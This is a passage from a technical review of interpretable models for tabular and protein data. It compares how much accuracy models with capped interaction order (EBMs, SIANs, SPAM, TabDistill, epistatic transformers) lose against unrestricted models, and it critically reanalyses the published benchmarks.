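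Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this on regression datasets. They began with the 48 that had only numerical features and removed a connected region from the middle of each. An evolutionary search chose the region by repeatedly proposing candidates, training a simple model (a nearest-neighbour method or a support vector machine) on the data outside each one, and moving towards the regions where that model failed. Some datasets were too large to process in reasonable time, and 40 usable ones remained.

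They then applied three exclusions:

- datasets where neither CoGA2M nor LightGBM reached an R² above 0 inside the removed region
- datasets where both models exceeded 0.9 there
- datasets where neither model exceeded 0.5 on ordinary test data

This left 22 datasets. The counts in the main text would leave 20, while the list in the supplement gives the stated 22.

From ordinary test data to the removed region, CoGA2M's R² fell by 0.247 less than LightGBM's on average (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 0.488). CoGA2M had the smaller drop on 18 of the 22 datasets, but the average depends heavily on two datasets. On one of these, a set of laptop prices, the difference was 2.117, because R² can be far below zero. LightGBM scored −2.356 in the removed region and CoGA2M scored −0.012. The first exclusion rule should have removed this dataset from the comparison. Without it, the average falls to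 0.158, and a one-sided t-test still gives a p-value of about 0.03. The median difference over all 22 datasets, 0.12, is a fairer summary.

CoGA2M's advantage over LightGBM seems real, but its cause is uncertain. CoGA2M both caps the order of interactions and fits smooth curves, whereas LightGBM's trees predict a constant wherever they have no data to split. The comparison included neither an EBM, which has the cap without the smoothness, nor a smooth network without the cap, and either would have helped separate the two explanations. The result reversed on Kin8nm, with CoGA2M losing 0.506 and LightGBM 0.360, as one would expect if the cap removes interactions that matter.

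### Tuning, ensembling and the choice of model

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how much effort went into the unrestricted models. TabArena's ratings show this for the same two models on the same 51 datasets.

| Settings | EBM | LightGBM | Expected share of datasets on which the EBM wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1,202 | 1,206 | 49% |
| Tuned | 1,236 | 1,450 | 23% |
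| Tuned and ensembled | 1,292 | 1,532 | 20% |

With default settings, LightGBM shows no advantage over the EBM, despite the EBM's limit on interactions. But tuning and ensembling raise LightGBM's rating by 326 points and the EBM's by only 90. The EBM has less to gain because it already averages many fits, and its slow feature-by-feature boosting works well without tuning. The result also depends on the choice of unrestricted model. CatBoost with default settings has a rating of 1,432, so the default EBM would beat it on only about 21% of datasets.

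When the outcome is numerical, averaging pairwise models produces another pairwise model. The averaged EBM is harder to inspect, though, because it may contain far more pairs than any of its members.

Smaller studies are more sensitive to these choices. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven GAM-based models with five black-box models, including XGBoost and CatBoost, on 20 datasets, half of them binary classification and half regression. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, the GAM-based models had competitive accuracy. This is compatible with TabArena, where the EBM matched or nearly matched LightGBM on about half of the datasets. A selection of 20 could easily include few of the datasets where the two differed more.

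The form of the pair terms matters too. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, replaced free-form surfaces with simple bumps. Each of his model's 15 terms is a stretched and tilted bell shape over two features, defined by eight numbers, with a different width on each side of its centre. A person can read such a term at a glance. He tested the model on six datasets by five-fold cross-validation, and ran the other models with their default settings or without tuning. Four of the datasets show the pattern:

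| Model | Order cap | Bike rentals (error) | Californian house prices (error) | Wine quality (error) | Diabetes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM without pairs | 1 | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.698 | 0.829 |
| BAM | 2 | 66.0 | 0.589 | 0.721 | 0.824 |
| NODE-GAM with pairs | 2 | 57.6 | 0.538 | 0.685 | 0.832 |
| EBM with pairs | 2 | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.667 | 0.831 |

The bike data contain strong pairwise interactions, and adding pair terms halves the EBM's error. Fifteen bumps achieve about two thirds of that reduction. On house prices and wine quality, BAM is less accurate than an EBM without pair terms, even though BAM can model pairs. Three models limited to pairs differ in error by up to 34% on the same dataset, as much as the gap between the EBM and LightGBM on the aerofoil data. A study that tested only BAM would greatly overstate how much accuracy is lost by limiting models to pairs.

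*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken, 2025) notes that additive neural networks often perform worse than XGBoost and tabular transformers. Its own model, NAMformer, adds a transformer that uses all features at once to a sum of single-feature networks. The paper reports that NAMformer matches ordinary tabular transformers and has the best average rank among the models it classes as interpretable, significantly ahead of a boosted pairwise model in second place. Because the transformer can use interactions of any order, this lead is another sign that something beyond pairs helps on the paper's datasets. The transformer also contributes to each prediction, so NAMformer's readable curves describe only part of it.

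The choice of datasets may raise or lower the measured accuracy loss. Only 39 of TALENT's 300 datasets met TabArena's criteria. TabArena excludes simulated data, which removes tasks such as Kin8nm, where a physical formula guarantees high-order interactions. TALENT keeps these tasks, but it also has more small tables, on which limiting the interaction order tends to reduce accuracy less.

### What noise hides

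A benchmark can reveal high-order interactions only if enough of the outcome is predictable. Suppose the features determine a share s of the variance in the outcome, the rest is noise, and 10% of the predictable variance comes from interactions above order 2. A perfect pairwise model then has a higher squared error than a perfect unrestricted model, by 0.1s of the total variance.

| Predictable share of the variance (s) | Excess error of the perfect pairwise model | Rows needed before the high-order terms help |
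|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 53 |
| 80% | 18% | 250 |
| 50% | 5% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 1% | 4,000 |

The function has the same proportion of high-order interaction in every row of the table, but the gap in error shrinks from 70% to 1%. The last column assumes that the high-order part consists of 100 equally important terms that the analyst already knows, each with the usual estimation error of the noise variance divided by the number of data rows. Real models also have to find the terms, which takes more data. With noisy outcomes, an unrestricted model may therefore fail to learn interactions that exist, and the measured gap will be smaller than even the second column suggests.

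The yes-or-no datasets in TabArena fit this pattern. On 11 of the 30, the tuned and ensembled LightGBM had an AUC below 0.8, meaning the outcome is hard to predict from the features. The EBM's median excess error was 0.5% on those 11 and 5.4% on the other 19, which included all four losses above 10%. Many of the 11 concern what people will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a customer will default on a credit card or whether a hospital will readmit a patient with diabetes. Such outcomes depend heavily on chance and unrecorded circumstances.

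On the hospital data, the EBM's AUC was 0.665 and LightGBM's was 0.672. A gap this small is compatible with a function made up of pairwise interactions, or with one full of high-order interactions that 71,518 noisy records were too few to reveal. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for inferring how the world works, but hardly matters for choosing a model for a table of this kind, since a pairwise model will predict about as well as any other.

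## Raising the cap one order at a time

Training one kind of model under a series of caps removes most of the differences in fitting that complicate a comparison between an EBM and LightGBM. Few researchers have done this above order 2, because training a separate shape function for each of the 4,060 triples in a 30-feature table would take too long. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, first train an ordinary network and then use it to choose which interactions to include.

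### Choosing interactions with a trained network

Building a Sparse Interaction Additive Network (SIAN) takes three steps:

1. Train an unrestricted network on all the features.
2. Measure how strongly each set of features interacts in that network, starting with single features and moving up one order at a time until the cap.
3. Give every set whose strength exceeds a threshold its own small network, and train all the small networks together as one additive model.

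The second step uses a method called Archipelago, which switches features between their actual values in a row and fixed baseline values. For a pair, it combines four outputs of the network:

f(both actual) − f(only the first actual) − f(only the second actual) + f(both at baseline)

Archipelago measures how much the model's output changes when one feature moves from its baseline to its actual value, first with a second feature at its actual value and then with the second feature at its baseline, and subtracts the second result from the first. The difference is zero if the two features do not interact. Archipelago divides it by the product of the two features' changes from baseline and squares the result. It does this once with all the other features at their actual values and once with them at their baselines, and averages the two scores. The SIAN procedure then averages over the validation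 rows.

The earlier function f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂x₃ shows how the score works, with actual values of +1 and baselines of −1. For features 1 and 2, the four outputs when x₃ = 1 are 4.5, −0.5, −2.5 and −1.5, which combine as 4.5 + 0.5 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 6. Dividing by 2 × 2 and squaring gives 2.25. When x₃ = −1 the result is 0.25, so the pair's score is the average, 1.25, which equals 1² + 0.5². Features 1 and 3 score 0.25, even though their term in the functional ANOVA is zero. Enouen and Liu prove that, for features coded ±1, a suitably scaled score for a set of features equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all products that contain the whole set.

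A three-way product therefore also raises the scores of its pairs and single features. The search depends on this because it tests a triple only if more than half of the triple's subsets have passed the threshold. Unlike FAST and greedy trees, the search can detect a parity, provided the network in the first step has learned it. On MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records with 30 features, the pairwise SIAN ended up with 45 of the 465 possible curves and surfaces.

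### Caps of 1, 2, 3 and 5

Enouen and Liu trained SIANs under four caps on seven datasets. The table gives the test mean squared error for the first five datasets and the AUC for the last two. The full network is an ordinary network with no cap, and the last column shows the pairwise version of NODE-GAM.

| Dataset | Cap 1 | Cap 2 | Cap 3 | Cap 5 | Full network | Pairwise NODE-GAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
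| Appliances Energy (error) | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 | 1.064 |
| Bike Sharing (error) | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 | 0.111 |
| California Housing (error) | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.222 |
| Wine Quality (error) | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.521 |
| Song Year (error) | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.806 |
| MIMIC-III (AUC) | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 | 0.826 |
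| Higgs (AUC) | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.811 |

On Appliances Energy, a dataset on electricity use in a house, the model with no interactions was the most accurate. A linear model (0.740) beat every SIAN with interactions, and XGBoost did worst (1.188). Household electricity use surely involves some interactions, such as between the hour and the day of the week, so the result shows only that, with 19,735 rows, these models lost more accuracy by overfitting than they gained from modeling interactions.

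On Bike Sharing, by contrast, the error falls by two thirds at order 2. Most of this drop comes from one pair of features, the hour and whether it is a working day. On working days demand peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while at weekends it stays steady through the afternoon. The surface for this pair and the temperature curve together explain 84% of the variance. Triples add almost nothing, and the error is higher again at a cap of 5. A single column with 48 values, one for each hour of each type of day, would turn this strong interaction into an effect of order 1.

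The full network's error on Bike Sharing is 0.374, barely lower than that of the SIAN with no interactions. The full network can represent pairwise functions, so it must have been badly fitted to this dataset, on which XGBoost's error was 0.157. The last two columns differ from the SIANs in more than the cap, so it is safest to compare the SIANs within a row, from cap 1 to cap 5. Pairs then account for most of the improvement on five of the six datasets that improve at all, and for less than half on the sixth, Song Year.

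### Whether Higgs and Song Year need more than five features at once

Higgs contains 11 million simulated particle collisions, and the task is to recognise those that produce a Higgs boson. In Song Year, the task is to predict the release year of 515,345 songs from 90 measurements of their sound. The full network beat the SIAN with a cap of 5 only on these two datasets, and Enouen and Liu infer that both contain important interactions among more than five features.

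That inference requires the SIAN to be close to the best possible model of order 5, and it isn't. The pairwise NODE-GAM beat it on both datasets, with an AUC of 0.811 against 0.802 on Higgs and an error of 0.806 against 0.821 on Song Year. Every pairwise function satisfies a cap of 5, so the best model under that cap must be at least as good as NODE-GAM. NODE-GAM's lead over the SIAN accounts for 43% of the gap between the SIAN and the full network on Higgs, and for half of it on Song Year. Interactions of orders 3 to 5 that the SIAN missed or fitted poorly could explain the rest.

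There are good reasons to expect a SIAN to fit poorly. Each of its small networks has hidden layers of 16, 12 and 8 units, so one with five inputs has about 400 weights, compared with about 49,000 in the full network on Higgs. The threshold also discards weak interactions, and on a dataset with millions of rows, many weak pairs together might matter. The steady gains from each higher cap on Song Year suggest that interactions above order 2 exist there, but they aren't evidence of any above order 5.

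### Adding triples to NODE-GAM

Enouen and Liu also extended NODE-GAM to triples, using the same search to choose them. On California Housing the squared error fell from 0.222 to 0.175, below that of every other model they tested, including XGBoost (0.229) and random forests (0.271). On Wine Quality the error fell from 0.521 to 0.496.

The Californian result is the clearest evidence in their study that order 3 matters, because the architecture stays the same and the gain is large, an 11% drop in root-mean-square error. On the same dataset, the EBM and CoGA2M, two quite different pairwise models, trailed LightGBM by 8% or 9%, so the gain from adding triples is about as large as the gap those models left. However, the paper reports no spread across runs for the third-order model and tests the extension on only two datasets.

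The choice of shape functions still mattered more than the cap. At order 2, switching from a SIAN to NODE-GAM lowered the error by 0.080, while raising the SIAN's cap from 2 to 5 lowered it by 0.030. Enouen and Liu suspect that SIAN's smooth surfaces miss block-by-block price differences within Los Angeles and San Francisco, which a tree-like model can capture.

One plotted triple combines latitude, longitude and the population of a census block. Large populations go with higher prices on the rural northern coast but not in the big cities, where blocks cover less area. Latitude and longitude only give the house's location, so this would be a pairwise interaction if the table recorded location as one variable, such as a district. When location is recorded as coordinates, any effect that varies from place to place has order 3 or more, which may be why triples help so much on this dataset.

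### Data needed at each order

In an appendix, Enouen and Liu estimate how quickly data requirements grow with the order of an interaction. Suppose a model estimates an interaction of n features by dividing each feature into r bins and averaging the outcomes in each of the rⁿ cells. If the bins are fine enough to follow the interaction, the averages beat a guess of zero only when each cell contains more rows than the ratio of the noise variance to the interaction's variance. With ten bins per feature and a ratio of four, a pair needs about 400 rows, a triple 4,000 and a set of five 400,000. A table of 20,000 rows could therefore support a few triples with this method but would be far too small for sets of five. Smoother methods need fewer rows, but they still need more for higher orders.

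According to the same appendix, high-order interactions also tend to be weaker. In the random smooth functions it considers, each added feature multiplies the variance of an individual interaction by between 0.5 and 0.82. But the number of possible interactions grows much faster than their variances shrink. With 30 features, the appendix's formula puts less than 0.1% of the variance at orders 1 and 2, and the typical order is 10 or more. Smoothness alone therefore cannot explain why pairwise models do so well on real tables. Real tasks must be far simpler than random smooth functions, or have columns that suit them unusually well.

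### Low-rank polynomials

Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, avoid choosing interactions at all. Their Scalable Polynomial Additive Models (SPAM) include every product of features up to a chosen degree, which also caps the interaction order. The difficulty is the number of coefficients. One of their datasets has 146,016 features and so about 10.7 billion pairs. SPAM writes the second-degree part of the polynomial as

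λ₁(u₁·x)² + λ₂(u₂·x)² + … + λᵣ(uᵣ·x)²

where each u is a list of weights, one per feature, and each λ is a number. The third-degree part uses cubes in the same way. The product x₁x₂ needs two directions, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. An exact copy of a polynomial can need as many directions as there are features, but SPAM learns only the r directions that reduce the error most. With 100 directions, the 10.7 billion coefficients shrink to about 14.6 million. Multiplying out the squares recovers the weight of any pair, so a person can still inspect it.

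The linear version of SPAM rescales the features before multiplying them. For second-degree terms it takes the square root of each feature's size and keeps its sign, so features of 0.5 and 0.6 have a product of about 0.55 rather than 0.30. The square of a positive feature then becomes the feature itself, so the model can't fit a curve to any single feature. The neural version first passes each feature through a small network. The surface for a pair is then a weight times a curve in one feature times a curve in the other, and each feature has the same curve in all its pairs. This is much more restrictive than an EBM, which fits a free grid of values for each pair.

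The table gives results on four datasets: house prices, credit risk (FICO), forest types (CoverType) and newsgroup post topics. A dash means Dubey and colleagues report no result.

| Model | Cap | California (error) | FICO (AUC) | CoverType (accuracy) | Newsgroups (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | 1 | 0.572 | 0.7993 | 73.6% | – |
| EBM | 1 | 0.559 | 0.7985 | 73.9% | – |
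| EBM | 2 | 0.492 | 0.7998 | – | – |
| SPAM, linear | 2 | 0.647 | 0.7940 | 77.3% | 84.7% |
| SPAM, linear | 3 | 0.641 | 0.7945 | 80.7% | 85.2% |
| SPAM, neural | 2 | 0.491 | 0.8011 | 77.7% | – |
| SPAM, neural | 3 | 0.487 | 0.8024 | 88.6% | – |
| Neural network | none | 0.501 | 0.7936 | 96.9% | 84.9% |
| XGBoost | none | 0.443 | 0.7925 | 88.6% | – |

On California Housing, linear SPAM with pairwise interactions has a larger error than either model without interactions, because those models fit a curve to each feature. Moving from degree 2 to degree 3 changes little except on CoverType.

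Dubey and colleagues conclude that pairwise interactions are enough to match or beat a neural network on every dataset in this group except CoverType. This is accurate except on Newsgroups, where they fall 0.2 points short, but a neural network is a weak baseline on some tabular datasets. On California Housing, XGBoost's error is 10% lower than that of neural SPAM with pairwise interactions.

The nine additional datasets allow a harder test because their results include XGBoost. SPAM with pairs beats XGBoost on three (MIMIC2, Credit and Epsilon), comes within about 1% of its error on two more, and trails on the other four (Higgs, the song dataset and two search-ranking datasets). The last column of the next table shows how much of the improvement from an additive model to XGBoost comes from adding pairs.

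| Dataset (error) | Neural additive model, cap 1 | SPAM, neural, cap 2 | XGBoost | Share of the improvement from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 0.297 | 0.275 | 0.233 | 34% |
| Yahoo search | 0.609 | 0.587 | 0.542 | 33% |
| Microsoft search | 0.582 | 0.567 | 0.554 | 55% |
| Song Year | 85.25 | 79.99 | 78.53 | 78% |

Pairs recover most of the improvement on Song Year, which makes it even less likely that this task depends heavily on interactions of more than five features. On Higgs, by contrast, SPAM makes 18% more errors than XGBoost, although its narrow pair surfaces may partly explain the gap.

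In Enouen and Liu's experiments, XGBoost did worse than a SIAN with no interactions on both Higgs and Song Year. Here it easily beats an additive model on both, so their XGBoost was probably poorly tuned.

CoverType is the table most likely to need interactions of order 3 or more. It has 581,012 rows, enough to estimate high-order terms, and neural SPAM gains 11 points of accuracy between degree 2 and degree 3. Dubey and colleagues then found that SPAM was underfitting and gave each feature eight curves instead of one. With the cap still at 3, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 94.1%, which closed about two thirds of the remaining gap to the neural network. An additive model with eight curves per feature reached only 75.5%, so interactions are essential here. Dubey and colleagues did not report SPAM at degree 2 with eight curves, so it is unclear how much of the 11-point gain came from triples and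 how much from making up for poorly fit pairs.

### Limiting the depth of boosted trees

The cap is simpler to vary in boosted trees, because limiting the depth of every tree to m limits the order of their sum to m. XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6, so its default cap is also 6. By default, LightGBM limits the number of leaves instead, which allows much higher orders.

Tuning the depth of boosted trees informally tests the effect of raising the cap on interaction order. Each additional level doubles the possible number of leaves, so deeper trees fit more at every step and overfit sooner. A fair comparison therefore requires retuning the learning rate and the number of trees at every depth. Some packages, including XGBoost, also accept interaction constraints, which list the features that may appear together on a path. An analyst can use these to allow deep trees on one chosen pair or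 triple and forbid every other combination, so that tree size no longer determines the cap.

### Triples taken from a foundation model

The network used to choose a SIAN's interactions can be a poor guide, as it was on Bike Sharing. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) starts from TabPFN-2, the pretrained transformer that led TabArena on the small datasets it could handle. Its method, TabDistill, hides different subsets of a row's features and records how TabPFN-2's prediction changes. It fits these changes with a short sum of interactions, each involving at most three features. It then passes the interactions that turn up most often across rows to an EBM.

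The TabDistill experiments used 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features. The EBM received between one and eight interactions, chosen by TabDistill, by FAST or by RuleFit, which extracts rules from a random forest. The comparison ranked nine methods, seven of them variants of TabDistill. With one interaction, TabDistill's average rank by R² on the regression datasets was 1.9, against 3.3 for FAST. With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.4 and 4.6. On the classification datasets, FAST was ahead by AUC at five and six interactions.

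Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and the design doesn't isolate the effect of the cap. A triple can express more than a pair, so a method that may choose triples has an advantage when the number of terms is fixed. Tables with at most nine features have at most 36 pairs, and an EBM could include them all. Comparing all pairs with all pairs plus some triples would test the cap directly, but Jia and colleagues don't report that comparison.

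Their case study of prices for 1,538 used Fiat 500s shows how small a visible three-way interaction can be. The interaction is between latitude, longitude and whether the car is a sport model. The table gives median prices in dollars.

| Location | Sport | Other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-west | 5,900 | 9,400 | 3,500 |
| South-east | 5,800 | 9,300 | 3,500 |
| North-west | 5,700 | 9,390 | 3,690 |
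| North-east | 5,500 | 9,800 | 4,300 |

Moving from west to east leaves the difference unchanged in the south and raises it by 610 dollars in the north. A pairwise model has to change the difference by the same amount in both. If the eight groups were equally common, the best pairwise model would miss each median by only 76 dollars, an eighth of 610, compared with an average absolute error of about 540 for the fitted models. The medians also aren't adjusted for differences in age and mileage between the groups, which could produce some of the pattern.

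An EBM with ten interactions chosen by TabDistill had a root-mean-square error of 714 on a single test set of about 500 cars, 3% lower than the 735 of an EBM with ten pairs chosen by FAST. Five of TabDistill's interactions had more than two features, and one had four despite the stated limit of three. CoGA2M, which uses only pairs, had an error 8% below LightGBM's on the same dataset, so smoother pair surfaces may reduce error more than triples here.

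Jia and colleagues also checked that TabPFN can learn interactions that an EBM with pairwise interactions cannot. They trained decision trees of depth 1 to 10 on artificial data with 15 features, relabeled the data with each tree's predictions, and trained both models on 7,000 of the relabeled rows. TabPFN reproduced the trees more accurately than the EBM. These labels have no noise, though, which makes high-order interactions much easier to learn than in most real tables.

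### Additive networks of any order

*Higher-order Neural Additive Models* and SIANs made additive networks with interactions of any order possible. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses such networks to study how much interpretability is lost at higher orders, and also reports accuracy. Adding all pairs to an additive network raised accuracy from 86.2% to 88.9% on California Housing, which the paper treats as a classification task, and from 66.5% to 67.4% on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records. Accuracy stayed at 85.2% on Heart Disease, but that test set has only 61 people.

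Refaeli and colleagues raised the cap further on Bike Sharing, using sparse models that divide the features into separate groups and allow interactions only within a group. Accuracy was 91.6% at order 2, 91.8% at order 3 and 93.0% at order 4. The largest permitted group also grew, from four features to five and then six, so each step added more pairs as well as a higher order. A network with all pairs and no higher-order interactions reached 92.3%, better than the sparse model with triples. They used one split of the data with 3,476 test rows, which gives each figure a standard error of about half a percentage point. The gain from order 2 to order 3 is about six more correct predictions. The gain from order 3 to order 4 is larger, but it could come from the bigger groups.

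On two medical datasets, the SIAN search settled on interactions of up to four features for Diabetes and up to three for Heart Disease. The SIANs were 2.6 and 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the full networks used to select their interactions. These gaps amount to four people out of 154 and two out of 61, so they are weak evidence that the restriction reduces accuracy.

The loss of interpretability is easier to measure. Refaeli and colleagues look for the smallest set of features that, when held fixed, keeps the predicted class the same however the other features vary within a small range. For additive networks without interactions, an earlier method finds this set with a number of checks proportional to the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues prove that once interactions reach some fixed order, finding it is as hard in the worst case as for an unrestricted network. Their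 algorithm took an average of about 4 minutes per prediction at order 2 and 15 minutes at order 3 on the sparse Bike Sharing models. At order 4, it found a usable explanation within an hour for only 1,096 of 3,450 predictions.

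## Proteins and molecules, where the units are given by nature

Tables rarely contain enough rows to show how three or five features act together, but biologists can produce the missing rows by experiment. A protein is a chain of amino acids, with one of 20 kinds at each position. Biologists can pick a few positions, build every combination of amino acids there, and measure how well each variant works. Each position is a feature defined by chemistry, so the analyst cannot lower the interaction order by choosing better columns.

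With all 20 amino acids allowed at each of four positions, a protein has 160,000 variants. A complete functional ANOVA of them has 76 independent coefficients for single positions, 2,166 for pairs, 27,436 for triples and 130,321 for all four positions together. Geneticists call the interactions between positions epistasis. Every combination occurs exactly once, so the features are independent and the variances of the terms add up to the total variance.

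### Twenty datasets and one output curve

*The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) reanalysed 20 datasets on proteins including antibodies, enzymes and fluorescent proteins. The experiments varied 3 to 16 positions, with 2 to 20 amino acids at each, giving between 32 and 160,000 possible variants. Each covered at least 40% of its possible variants, and repeated measurements had a squared correlation above 0.9.

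Park and colleagues fitted models with interaction order capped at 1, 2 and 3. Each model sums its terms and passes the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters for the lowest and highest measurable values. The table shows the models' median R² on variants left out of the fit.

| Order cap | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
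| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With the curve, the pairwise model explained at least 92% of the variance in every dataset, and adding three-way interactions never raised R² by more than 0.04. In six datasets, the pairwise model's error never exceeded a fifth of the measured range. In the others, it did for between 0.02% and 2% of variants.

Several earlier studies had reported extensive high-order epistasis. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the output scale and to measuring every effect relative to one natural sequence, the wild type. To see how both matter, suppose the wild type has a score of 4, each of three mutations lowers the score by 3, and the measured function is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The function is then 0.98 with no mutations, 0.73 with one, 0.12 with two and 0.01 with all three.

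| Way of counting | Each single effect | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured function, relative to the wild type | −0.25 | −0.36 | +0.86 |
| Measured function, share of variance over all eight variants | 30% | 0.2% | 9% |

On the measured scale, the three-way term is the largest when effects are defined relative to the wild type. When effects are instead averaged over all eight variants, single effects explain 90% of the variance on that scale, and they explain all of it on the score scale.

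Measuring interactions relative to the wild type also magnifies noise. A five-way term calculated that way combines 32 separate measurements, so its noise variance is 32 times that of one measurement. Averaging over all variants of 13 positions with two possible amino acids each instead divides the noise variance by 8,192.

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, object that the method isn't new. They show that it is equivalent to the least-squares methods many of the original studies used, and argue that the two sides differ only in how they interpret the fitted parameters. A model with all terms up to a given order does make the same least-squares predictions whichever sequence serves as the reference. The objection therefore doesn't change the R² values, but it undercuts the claim that a better method revealed them.

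The output curve affects the result more. Without it, a pairwise model leaves 13% of the variance unexplained in the median dataset, and adding three-way interactions recovers 8 of those 13 percentage points. The curve is physically justified because many proteins switch between a working and a non-working state, with the score acting like the energy difference between them, and because instruments have upper and lower limits. In simulations with only three-way effects on the score, the curve did not let models capped below three-way interactions explain any variance. But lower-order terms could not capture any part of those effects, so the test doesn't rule out that the curve absorbs part of a more ordinary interaction.

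In one antibody dataset, the curve raised the R² of the model with a cap of 1 from 0.01 to 0.97. But 99.9% of the 65,536 variants bound too weakly to detect, so nearly all the variance comes from the 81 variants above the detection limit. The data contain almost no information about interactions among the rest.

### Three-way effects with a physical cause

Studies of single proteins find high-order terms. Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, measured all 8,192 combinations of the 13 mutations that separate two versions of a fluorescent protein. They found many high-order interactions, though these were only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. *Evolutionary interplay between structure, energy and epistasis in the coat protein*, a study of a family of viruses that infect bacteria, reports energy terms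 of orders 2 to 5 that are similar in size. In these viruses, high-order terms can cancel pairwise ones, so the total energy of some variants looks additive.

One of the 20 datasets covers four positions of GB1, part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* traces some of GB1's high-order epistasis to crowding. Three of the positions share a space in the protein's core. Beneficial variants were most common when the three amino acids there had a total volume of about 200 to 300 cubic ångströms, and a larger total overpacks the core.

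A preference for a total volume across three amino acids is a real three-way constraint, yet the pairwise model explained at least 92% of the variance on GB1. Such a preference is fairly easy to approximate with pairwise terms. If the penalty were (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ − 250)², multiplying out the square would give only single-position terms and products of two volumes, so three amino acids that all touch one another can still produce an effect of order 2.

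A complete experiment can determine how much variance each order explains, for the positions and amino acids it includes and on a stated output scale. It doesn't measure the effects of changing positions the experimenter held fixed. Park and colleagues note that their datasets left most of each protein unchanged, which presumably preserved its overall shape. A mutation that changes the shape could alter many pairwise interactions at once, which is a high-order effect.

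Counting gives another reason for caution. In the table, every pair has the same variance and every triple has a fiftieth of it.

| Positions varied | Pairs | Triples | Variance of all triples relative to all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1% |
| 16 | 120 | 560 | 9% |
| 34 | 561 | 5,984 | 21% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 65% |

Three-way interactions too weak to matter among four positions could matter a great deal across a whole protein. Park and colleagues found that the share explained at low orders was unrelated to the number of positions, but none of their datasets had more than 16 positions.

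### A transformer with a fixed maximum order

Experiments can't test every possible sequence of a larger protein. According to *Learning sequence-function relationships with scalable, interpretable Gaussian processes*, one dataset on the outer shell of the virus AAV2 covers 42,328 variants at 28 positions, out of about 2.7 × 10³⁶ possible sequences. A model with a separate coefficient for every interaction would need 136,458 coefficients for pairs and another 22 million for triples.

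Sethi and Zhou, in *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships*, avoid separate coefficients by modifying a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. A transformer keeps one vector per position. Each attention layer replaces a position's vector with a weighted sum over all positions. Each weight is the product of a "query" computed from the position being updated and a "key" computed from the other position. An ordinary transformer also applies nonlinear functions in every layer, so its interaction order has no limit.

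The epistatic transformer has no nonlinear functions inside its layers. After the first layer, each vector is a sum of terms that involve two positions. The second layer multiplies queries and keys that each involve two positions, so the products involve up to four. The vectors being summed don't raise this limit, because they are always the original amino-acid vectors and each involves only a position already included in its key. If they came from the previous layer, the order could reach five. With M layers the cap is 2ᴹ, so one, two and three layers give caps of 2, 4 and 8. A single sigmoid at the end plays the same role as in Park and colleagues' models.

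Sethi and Zhou first simulated 13 positions with known interactions. Single effects accounted for 10% of the variance, effects up to order 2 for 30%, up to order 4 for 70% and up to order 8 for all of it. The network's test R² at each cap was slightly below these figures, so it gives a conservative estimate of how much each order contributes.

They then trained the network on ten real datasets, some covering a full-length protein. A model with single effects and the sigmoid already had an R² above 0.55 on every dataset, and about 0.9 on several. The gains from higher caps varied widely:

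- On the abundance of GRB2-SH3, a small protein domain with 34 varied positions, orders above 2 explained 15% of the total variance, nearly two thirds of what all interactions explained.
- On the AAV2 shell and two light-sensitive or fluorescent proteins (CreiLOV and ppluGFP), they supplied between a fifth and a third of the variance due to interactions.
- On one segment of a yeast enzyme (His-S12), interactions of any order added little or nothing.
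- When the training data combined four related fluorescent proteins, interactions raised R² by 12%, and pairs supplied about 85% of that gain.

An ordinary attention layer, which has no cap on interaction order, improved R² by at most 1% over the network capped at order 8. On these datasets, interactions of order 8 or below therefore give nearly all the accuracy a transformer can reach, and on most of them order 2 is enough.

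High orders mattered more for sequences far from the training data. Sethi and Zhou trained on a random 20% of the AAV2 variants and grouped the test variants by their average number of differences from the training set. Near the training data, models capped at order 4 did no better than models capped at order 2. Beyond ten differences, orders 3 to 8 supplied almost the entire gain over single effects, or 10% to 12% of the variance. Dimitriadis and colleagues found the opposite on tabular data, where the pairwise spline model lost less accuracy than LightGBM in regions without data.

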